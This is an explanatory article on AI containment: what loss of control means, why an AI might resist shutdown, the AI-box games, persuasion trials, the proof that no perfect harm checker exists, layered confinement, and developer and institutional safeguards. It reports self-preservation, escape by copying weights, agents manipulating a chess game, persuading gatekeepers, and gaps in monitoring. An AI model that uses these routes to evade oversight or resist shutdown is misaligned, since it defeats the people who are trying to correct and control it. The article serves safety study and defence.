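# Could cooperating human institutions contain an AI that tries to break out of human control?

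## What does breaking out mean, and what would count as containment?

AI containment means keeping an AI system within the limits its developer or operator has authorised, or stopping it from spreading and acting once it has exceeded them. The worry behind it predates computers. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for fear of what they might become, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener later raised the concern seriously. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, progress in AI has revived the concern, and experts still disagree widely about how seriously to take it. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

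Whether companies, governments and other institutions could together contain an AI that worked against them depends partly on how such an AI runs and partly on what "control" means.

### Weights, compute and agents

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company that trains the model is its developer, and a customer or other organisation that runs it is an operator. Running a model takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. The strongest models need many specialised chips, while small ones can run on a laptop. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model, and can run many copies of it at once. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once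 other people have downloaded them.

By itself, a model only produces output, such as text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools such as a browser or a command line and has it work on a task over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command.

An agent escapes when it reaches networks or hardware that its developer or operator did not authorise. It may act on outside computers while its model still runs on the developer's chips, in which case the developer can stop it by ending the run but cannot undo what it has already done. Or its weights may be copied to other people's hardware, in which case switching off the original does not stop the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model, when given the opportunity, copied to new servers what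 researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. The models that the report covered could not reliably manage other steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. In February 2026, the report also judged that agents could not sustain a long independent campaign. That judgement is now dated, because agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

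### Competing definitions of loss of control

The same report uses "loss of control" only for cases where nobody controls an AI system and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". By this definition, if an agent escaped onto the open internet and its developer shut it down the same afternoon, that would not be a loss of control.

Other bodies use different definitions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI requires developers to assess the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify,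 or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). A model could meet the EU wording while still running only on its developer's computers and without hurting anyone.

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can recover from it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared definitions for the safety lab Apollo Research, note that the EU wording leaves room for regaining control, whereas several others imply that this is impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still takes the stricter view, with the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". If loss of control is irreversible by definition, institutions can only try to prevent it. The 2026 safety report leaves them room to act afterwards, because its words "extremely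 costly" allow for cases in which people have lost control but could still regain it.

The definition also determines when to raise the alarm. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would define loss of control to include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which covers many everyday malfunctions. Stix and colleagues fear that loose definitions will cause false alarms, and that people will then stop believing warnings. They sort scenarios into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Institutions that act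 after an escape can hope to make a difference mainly in bounded cases, and to keep them from becoming strict ones.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control over the AI matters only as a means of keeping control over things such as the food supply. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, if the disruption is severe enough. The safety report's definition is more practical for judging whether an escaped system has been stopped, but Chin and colleagues' definition is better suited to judging how well people can carry on while the system is still at large.

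### Escape, accident and misuse

Most people picture breaking out as a system working against its overseers. A common explanation is that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise without anyone's ill will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In this field, words such as "deception" describe a system's outputs and their effects, and do not imply that the system is conscious.

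People can also lose control of AI by accident, without facing an adversary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts a loss of control as accidental when many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, somewhat like a stock market flash crash, or when a society becomes so dependent on AI that it can no longer agree to switch it off. The distinction matters in practice because an accidental spiral stops when someone breaks the connection between the systems, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever people do.

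Some people want an AI to be free of control, or use one as a weapon. The safety report says their possible motives include malice, the belief that less human control would be a good thing, and emotional attachment to an AI. As long as a criminal directs the system, the case is misuse, because someone still controls it. It becomes loss of control when the criminal can no longer stop the system. A human accomplice makes containment harder because a person can pay bills, pass identity checks and restart what others have shut down, but also easier because the police can arrest a person.

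### Why a system might resist being switched off

Suppose a company assigns an agent to keep its web shop profitable for a year. If someone switches the agent off in March, it earns nothing from April onwards, so it can achieve more of its goal by staying on, even if nobody has told it to value its own existence. The same reasoning applies to almost any other long-term goal, and to money and compute as well as survival. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the general thesis, known as instrumental convergence, that an agent strongly directed at a goal can be expected to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because these help with nearly every objective.

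Sceptics reply that AI systems need not have a drive to survive. Animals fear death because natural selection weeded out those that did not, and models did not evolve this way. But the argument does not depend on a survival instinct, because a system could resist being stopped simply to achieve its goal. The sceptics' stronger objection is that developers could train a model to treat an order to stop as the end of its job. The argument holds only for systems that pursue outcomes persistently over time, and experiments are needed to find out how closely any given model fits that description.

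The experiments so far are suggestive. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in leading models, cites work by Bondarenko and colleagues in which agents told to beat a chess engine manipulated the game when they were losing. They did so because the rules stood in the way of the goal, not to preserve themselves. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies on eight properties relevant to loss of control. They found the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication, on which two studies gave conflicting results, "speculative". These labels grade the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use, and all of them concerned models available up to mid-2025. The case for preparing therefore rests more on the theory and the size of the possible harm than on demonstrated behaviour.

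Uuk and colleagues also separate alignment from control. A system that reliably pursued its developers' aims would stay controllable, but good enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control. Containment is the attempt to control a misaligned system in this way.

### Preventing, stopping and withstanding

Prevention succeeds if the system never acts on networks or hardware outside its authorised limits and no unauthorised copy of its weights exists. This standard is strict, because a single unauthorised copy can undo years of success. It is also hard to verify, since an escape may go undetected.

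Gruetzemacher divides stopping an escaped system into two parts. People first have to end its ability to spread and act freely, though it may survive in some confined form. They then have to remove the remaining threat before lifting the emergency measures, because reconnecting the networks while a dormant copy remains would put them back where they started. Success therefore means that normal life can resume without the system becoming active again.

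If people cannot stop a system quickly, they have to withstand the damage it does. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which makes resilience part of national strategy. People have withstood the damage if food, medicine and electricity keep reaching them, governments keep functioning, and the damage stays small enough to leave a real choice about what to do next. Resilience also makes it easier to stop a system. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a network shutdown if they know hospitals can withstand it.

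### What institutions would have to do

The institutions involved include developers, cloud companies that rent out compute, network operators, regulators, security agencies and governments. To contain an AI together, they must notice that something is wrong and tell one another, since the company that sees the first sign seldom owns all the machines at risk. They must agree on what is happening, including who or what is behind an attack (attribution), and on what to do. Someone must have the authority to act, through either legal power over a data centre or access to a kill switch, which is a technical or legal means of stopping a running system. They must do all this faster than the system spreads.

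These five requirements resemble the control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues take from engineering and management theory. Several of the failures they list are familiar from large bureaucracies, such as indicators that lag behind events, paralysis over a decision, and measures taken at the wrong moment. A failure at any one step is enough to defeat the whole loop, so even a regulator with full legal powers is of no use if nobody informs it.

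Speed is the hardest requirement for institutions to meet by effort alone. Take a hypothetical system whose running copies double every day. Governments that need a week to agree on a response will face 128 times as many copies as when they started, and shutting copies down helps only if they disappear faster than new ones appear. One remedy is to agree on a response in advance. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that international organisations can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for consensus between states. It gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, whose existing arrangements could extend to AI-driven financial shocks. When Somani and colleagues surveyed preparations for AI escapes in 2025, developers and governments had no common framework for analysing the risk and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

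### Moderately capable agents and superintelligence

The answer may well depend on the kind of AI. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have entrenched themselves in infrastructure. A highly capable system that has just escaped still depends on chips and networks that people can identify, which gives defenders a short time to act. A swarm of moderately capable agents copying themselves across cloud servers and household devices is hard to eradicate because there are so many of them, even though no single agent is formidable. The worst case is a system that is both capable and entrenched, has countermeasures ready, and may control money or physical assets.

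Institutions have advantages over a moderately capable agent. The agent needs compute that somebody owns and pays for, and its mistakes leave traces that investigators can follow. Those advantages shrink against a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could presumably foresee the standard responses and exploit any quarrel among the institutions, so they would have to rely almost entirely on preventing it from breaking out.

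Gruetzemacher is less fatalistic. He argues that defenders need not outsmart such a system if they build barriers based on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. Such barriers include power supplies that people can cut by hand and machines that obey only cryptographically authorised commands. But people would have to install them beforehand, and someone would still hold the keys that authorise commands. The RAND work he draws on therefore aims to leave a superintelligence only routes that carry a serious chance of failure or discovery, such as persuading a person.

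## Why not simply keep the system locked in?

The simplest proposal for preventing an escape is to run the AI on a sealed computer, allow it only to answer questions, and let people decide what to do with the answers. Researchers call the sealed computer an "AI box" and an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". A boxed oracle cannot send money, hire anyone or copy its weights to another machine. As long as the box stays sealed, the oracle can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, so much of the debate about confinement concerns those people.

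### Every answer is also an influence

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler expected superhuman machines and thought people could use their results safely if rules or physical barriers constrained the machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the keepers would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, ample time to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. Vinge also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would then build a looser, more dangerous version.

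The philosopher David Chalmers later considered the ideal box, a simulated world from which no information leaks out, and concluded that it was impossible or at least pointless. People have to observe a system to use it, and what they observe can influence them. He added that no information should leak in either, because a system that has read human texts can work out how people think and what might sway them. Today's language models do not meet this condition, since developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. Chalmers still favoured simulated worlds for the early stages of development, when a system might not yet be able to exploit what it knew.

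One response is to limit how much the AI can communicate. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracles, AIs that only answer questions, in 2012. In the same year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested letting an AI give only yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries one bit of information. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million messages, which leaves little room for a persuasive argument, whereas a page of prose carries thousands of bits. But people must already have thought of the options. Twenty answers can pick one compound from a list of a million candidate drugs, but they cannot describe a compound that nobody has listed or explain why it works. A single wrong answer can also do harm, for example if the question is whether a reactor design is safe.

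The software that isolates the system also has to be secure. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) checked the public record of security flaws in the main products for isolating software. Every major product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. Even with the network cable unplugged, a system could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware it runs on. They also point out that inconvenience is a security risk, because a researcher will eventually disable some essential part of a container that gets in the way of the work.

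### The AI-box games

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a game to people who insisted that they could always refuse to let an AI out, whatever it told them. He would play the AI and one of them would play the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

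The players agreed on no rules for these two games except secrecy and the minimum length. Yudkowsky wrote a protocol afterwards and says he had voluntarily kept to his side of it. Under this protocol, the AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including plain stubbornness. The AI's player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say that the AI has supplied one, and the gatekeeper must accept this but does not have to release the AI.

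Yudkowsky reported the rest of his record in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. That brought his record to three wins in five games.

Yudkowsky has not published what he said to the gatekeepers, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent. His reason for the secrecy is that readers of a transcript would say the argument would not have worked on them, and would learn nothing about what might. He has said only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". As a result, no one can check whether the gatekeepers yielded to a good argument, to fatigue or to interest in the story, and no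 one can use the transcripts to train future gatekeepers.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the games were a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with any underlying success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. But Yudkowsky played the AI every time, and the gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the subject. They also knew that releasing him would harm nobody, which may have made it easier to give in. On the other hand, a real AI could offer real cures and real money. Still, even one win refutes the claim that a person who has resolved to say no cannot be talked out of it.

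Later players have mostly added anecdotes. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by a player called Tuxedage, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage also rewrote the rules after finding them lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat. Players choose whether to write up their games, and a surprising defeat makes a better story than two hours of refusals, so the published accounts probably overstate how often the AI gets out.

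The rules also leave out most of the safeguards an institution would add. One gatekeeper holds sole power to release the AI, may not consult real friends, and may not make the AI argue before a simulated committee. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which a majority of several gatekeepers must agree, or in which a gatekeeper can physically release the AI but isn't authorized to. These variants are much closer to a well-run laboratory, and he left it to others to try them.

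### What persuasion trials have measured

Controlled trials provide firmer numbers on the milder question of how far AI models can shift ordinary people's beliefs. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates the opponent also received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64 per cent of the cases where their persuasiveness differed. Without them, the researchers found no clear difference between GPT-4 and a human.

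A gatekeeper, however, has something to lose by giving in. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial closer to that situation. In it, 1,242 people took part in a quiz that paid for correct answers, while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong one. Participants chose the answer promoted by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for human persuaders who were paid for success. The model was more persuasive than the humans whether it was promoting right answers or wrong ones.

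Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials to find out what makes a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, they tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using a bigger model. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

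The participants in these trials were answering quiz questions or forming opinions on policy, and most had no firm commitment to defend. A trained gatekeeper who expects manipulation should be harder to persuade, and no trial has shown a model persuading such a person to release it from real containment. But developers have since replaced the models tested with stronger ones, and the conversations lasted minutes, whereas a gatekeeper might work with the same system for months. Requiring several people to approve a release helps to the extent that their mistakes are independent, but if they all read the same misleading report, they may all make the same mistake.

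### The proof that no perfect checker exists

A program that inspects the AI before anyone runs it could help guard against human error, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no such program can be perfect. They describe an AI as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input. A perfect checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), would always finish running and would answer "true" exactly when running *R* on *D* would harm people. A controller would then block every program that got a "true" and allow the rest.

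The proof rests on a result by Alan Turing from 1936. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, or halt, or run forever. A modern version of his reasoning starts by assuming that a perfect halting tester exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code, loops forever if the tester predicts that it will halt, and halts if the tester predicts that it will loop forever. The tester is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

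Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting tester:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and run *T* in isolation, so that the run itself cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that run ever ends, carries out some harmful act that takes a finite time.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts on *I*. If *T* runs forever, the program never gets to the harmful act.
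4. Give HaltHarm to the perfect checker. It answers "true" exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
5. This works for every *T* and every *I*, so the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, and therefore the perfect checker cannot exist.

For example, *T* could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. A checker would have to settle his conjecture to determine whether the matching HaltHarm program is dangerous. Other choices of *T* would require it to solve many other hard problems.

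Alfonseca and colleagues extend their theorem from arbitrary programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the world. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes this step. It points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, while engineers only need to know about the particular program they are checking. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary code and write it in a way that makes it easier to verify.

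To show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, about 40 machines with only five internal states had still not been resolved. No general method exists for deciding whether such machines halt, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by working through the particular cases, with a proof that a computer checked.

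A checker can also wrongly refuse harmless programs without letting harmful ones through. The theorem concerns a checker that blocks everything harmful and allows everything else. If people drop the second requirement, they can build one that allows a program only when it finds a proof of safety within, say, an hour. Such a checker would refuse the Goldbach program without settling the conjecture. It would never allow a harmful program, provided that its definition of harm and its model of the world were right, but it would refuse many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice people would have to accept some small error rate. With a cautious checker, those errors could all be refusals of harmless programs.

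Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that harm can be defined precisely in a programming language, but nobody knows how to do this for a system that advises governments or designs medicines. They argue that existing methods for proving software correct suit only narrow tasks, such as train scheduling. CSER agrees that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice. A cautious checker might therefore refuse nearly every useful AI, which brings back the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

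The title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* also overstates what the theorem proves. The theorem is about predicting what a program will do, but a physical barrier works without prediction. A computer in a sealed room with no connections stays there whether or not anyone can tell if its program halts. Vinge and Babcock describe the obstacles to that kind of confinement, which are persuadable people, flawed software and the wish to get some use out of the machine.

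### Several weak barriers instead of one perfect one

If no single barrier is reliable, engineers can stack several. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranges them in four levels modelled on the safety systems of a nuclear power plant.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor physics that limits a runaway reaction | A design and goals that limit the damage from a failure |
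| 2 | Monitoring and emergency control rods | Limits on self-improvement, alarms and automatic shutdown |
| 3 | The containment building | Isolation from networks and from the outside world |
| 4 | The exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Measures against an AI already at large |

The "treacherous turn" in the title is Bostrom's term for the moment when a system that has so far cooperated starts working against its operators. Turchin puts most of his hope in the second level, because a system cannot hide a plan until it has decided to hide it. For a short time, perhaps only a millisecond, a monitoring program could read the intention. This works only if the system's reasoning is legible, and Turchin acknowledges that the inner workings of neural networks mostly are not. He regards the box itself, at the third level, as a late resort with perhaps a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hostile AI.

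Layers are attractive because their chances of failure multiply. If four barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. Even weak barriers help if there are enough of them. Turchin calculates that thirty measures, each of which fails nine times out of ten, would all fail together only about 4 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they depend heavily on independence. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a single flaw that defeats every layer, such as a dishonest administrator with access to all of them, the total risk cannot fall below 5 per cent, however many layers engineers add. A capable adversary would look for such a flaw. Turchin cites a related objection by Yudkowsky, that an agent strong enough to pass one stage may be strong enough to pass them all.

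The risk also grows with each use of the system. Turchin imagines an oracle with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error per question. The chance of avoiding disaster is about 90 per cent over 1,000 questions, 37 per cent over 10,000, and almost zero over 100,000. He therefore recommends keeping the most powerful systems for a few questions that nothing else can answer, and having them design narrower tools for the rest. Commercial AI is used in the opposite way, with a popular chatbot answering 1,000 questions in well under a minute.

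Turchin suggests that at some level of ability an AI may be useful but still controllable. His guess, which he calls intuitive, is that a system equal to about ten people working together would be safe enough to confine, while one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences he lists. He also describes failures that no barrier would catch, because the system never tries to get out and people carry out the plan for it. An AI might sincerely give bad advice whose effects show up only decades later, as in Stanisław Lem's book of essays *Summa Technologiae*, where a machine changes the recipe for toothpaste to lower human fertility.

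### Confinement and the world outside the box

Confining an AI protects only against that AI, not against one that a less careful laboratory is building. Turchin thinks that careful confinement could even give reckless projects an advantage, because a confined AI cannot gain a decisive lead over other AIs, and a less well-confined one elsewhere might then get out of control. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to show where confinement fits among other defences. Engineers use this kind of diagram to trace an accident back to the failures that would have to combine to cause it.

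In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Superintelligence must be possible through an AI that improves itself, and somebody must build an AI that can start the process. Containment must fail. People must fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Barrett and Baum attach no probabilities to these conditions. Because all six must hold, preventing any one prevents the catastrophe. Halving the chance of one, given the others, halves the total risk, so confinement can be worth having even if it is imperfect.

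Barrett and Baum further divide containment into efforts to stop an AI from becoming superintelligent and efforts to stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. Their model includes two methods for the second task. Confinement restricts the AI through its own hardware or software. Enforcement relies on other AIs to hold it back, which works only if they are both able and motivated to do so. The two methods can fail for different reasons. A flaw in the AI's confinement would not disable the enforcing AIs, and confinement could still hold if those AIs pursued aims of their own, although a superintelligence might defeat both methods.

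Barrett and Baum's model includes institutions mainly as review boards, which could require a project to use containment or steer money away from dangerous research. They note that a board may misjudge a project, overlook a secret one or have no power over one in another country. Their definition of containment includes measures taken by the rest of society, outside the AI itself, but their model leaves those measures out. It therefore omits most of what cloud companies, network operators and governments could do after an escape.

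By the time of these later works, few writers who took confinement seriously proposed it as a complete answer. It protects less well as the system becomes more capable, so it is least reliable when the danger is greatest. It also sacrifices more of the system's usefulness, because a highly capable system is valuable largely for what it is allowed to do. Turchin presents confinement as an additional measure that might hold an AI of roughly human ability and so prevent the step to superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues call it "not a long-term solution" and want it for the more limited purpose of testing whether a system has learned what people value and accepts correction. A system that truly had both properties would no longer need to be confined, but the tests have to be run in confinement because an unsafe system would have good reason to falsify the results if it could access them.

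## What can a developer do to prevent an escape?

The developer is the first institution that has to supply the staff, equipment and rules needed to confine an AI. It holds the weights, controls the chips, chooses the tests, and will often see the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal use, and release to customers. A model could escape at any of these stages, even during training, when few outsiders know that it exists.

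### Layers of protection

Developers have to protect the model's weights above all, because they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's hardware. Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encryption of unreleased weights, in storage and in transit, among the measures OpenAI recommends. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so developers also restrict which people and programs can access those computers. Anthropic is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replacing some outside software with its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes the news site TechCrunch. These measures also work against thieves and dishonest employees, who need the same file as an escaping AI agent.

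Isolating a model during training and testing protects the outside world from attacks the model might make on real computers, either because it is misaligned or merely because someone set up the test badly. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that its monitoring automatically stops the work if a model reaches the internet anyway. The automatic stop guards against unnoticed flaws in the isolation. Full isolation becomes impractical once a model is deployed, since a coding agent, for example, needs access to code.

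Developers have to limit what each agent can reach. An agent that repairs one program should get the files for that program and a temporary password, but no access to the payroll or the next model's weights. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. It limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause, so it helps even when nobody can tell whether a model is misaligned.

An agent can still misuse the access it needs for its job, so developers use software, often including other AI models, to monitor agents and alert staff to anything suspicious. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff must halt a process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Staff therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop it. Monitoring is still far from complete.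 Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* cites tests that Anthropic reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten trials, the monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

Staff must then be able to stop the agent. As Axios points out, a powerful model runs across many machines, so unplugging one won't stop it. Staff need to know where the agent is running, and they need a command that reaches all those machines and a way to cancel its passwords. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes any time before the order is given, and halting the output does not undo what the agent has already changed. Somani and colleagues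 recommend clear rules for passing an alarm up the chain of command, and regular drills to test them. A drill can show whether the engineer on night duty knows whom to call and is willing to interrupt an expensive training run.

Developers can require several people to approve the most dangerous steps, such as copying weights or connecting a test environment to the internet. This protects against a single person who is persuaded by an AI, bribed by a criminal or careless under a deadline. It adds very little protection, however, if the others approve only because the first person did.

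Finally, a developer can decide not to train a model, or not to deploy one it has trained. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, describes conditions for halting development in several companies' policies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The long-term aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The people who want to continue would then have to show that continuing is safe. Not training a model is the only safeguard that works even if all the others would fail, but it also costs a company the most.

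### The Apollo playbook

Apollo Research, which distinguishes three increasing degrees of loss of control ("deviation", "bounded" and "strict"), has turned limited access into a procedure. Because researchers still understand too little about which of a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things that people can decide from outside: the deployment context (the purpose and setting in which the system works), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those means).

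A power company that wanted an AI agent to forecast demand and plan repairs would first examine the deployment context. Stix and colleagues class critical infrastructure as high-stakes, and a blackout can disrupt water pumps, hospitals and phone networks. The company should trace such chains of failure beforehand and have a team play the attacker to find any it missed.

The developer would then check whether the task requires each affordance. Forecasting requires readings from the grid but no connection to the switches that control it. The agent could work from a copy of the readings, supplied over a one-way link so that the agent can't send anything back. To order spare parts, it could use a form with a spending limit instead of an e-mail account that lets it write to anyone.

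The last step is to set the agent's permissions. The company might let the agent draft a plan for rerouting power but allow only an engineer to carry it out. This would be slow in a storm, when hundreds of lines fail at once. Stix and colleagues advise weighing such delays against the risk of reducing human oversight. As a compromise, the company could let the agent reconnect a few local lines by itself, within limits enforced by separate equipment. The company should also send any request for wider access to someone who does not work with the agent every day, because a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it.

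These limits affect how bad a failure can become. If an agent has no control over the grid and an engineer follows its bad advice, the result might be a local outage, which would count as a deviation. An agent with direct control of the whole network could black out a region and obstruct the repairs, which could amount to bounded loss of control. The power company sets most of these limits, but the developer can supply the agent with narrow permissions by default, warn the customer about widening them, or refuse the sale.

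Stix and colleagues at Apollo expect the limits to loosen over time, because companies gain money and governments gain strategic advantages by giving AI more to do. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so even perfectly aligned systems would leave some danger. The researchers think a society in this state is highly likely to face such a threat eventually. They want governments and developers to contain the danger indefinitely through emergency plans, rules on acceptable uses, testing and monitoring.

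Stix and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether the yearly risk stays high or falls. With a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such event over 50 years is about 64 per cent. If safeguards halve the risk every year, the chance never exceeds about 4 per cent. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and nobody has the data to tell which path is closer to the truth. For the risk to fall, safeguards would have to improve faster than access and abilities grow, which would be difficult.

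### What the companies have promised

Apollo counts AI research among the high-stakes settings. Agents inside a developer may work close to the weights, the training code and the safety tests. The largest developers have written policies for these risks, but some commit themselves more firmly than others.

The present version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines levels of dangerous capability, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes risk tiers for loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April, and ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, sets out its main commitments. Microsoft has a draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026 in *Microsoft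 Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

| Company | What prompts action | What the company undertakes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI with the access and ability to commit serious sabotage; later, AI that can automate AI research | Regular public risk reports; delay in two competitive situations | Whether it would delay in other situations |
| OpenAI | A model that reaches a "Critical" capability level | Safeguards during development, even if it plans no release | Leaders may reject their safety advisers' recommendations |
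| Google DeepMind | A model with critical capability risks | Internal approval before a broad release | When to inform governments, which depends on its own assessment |
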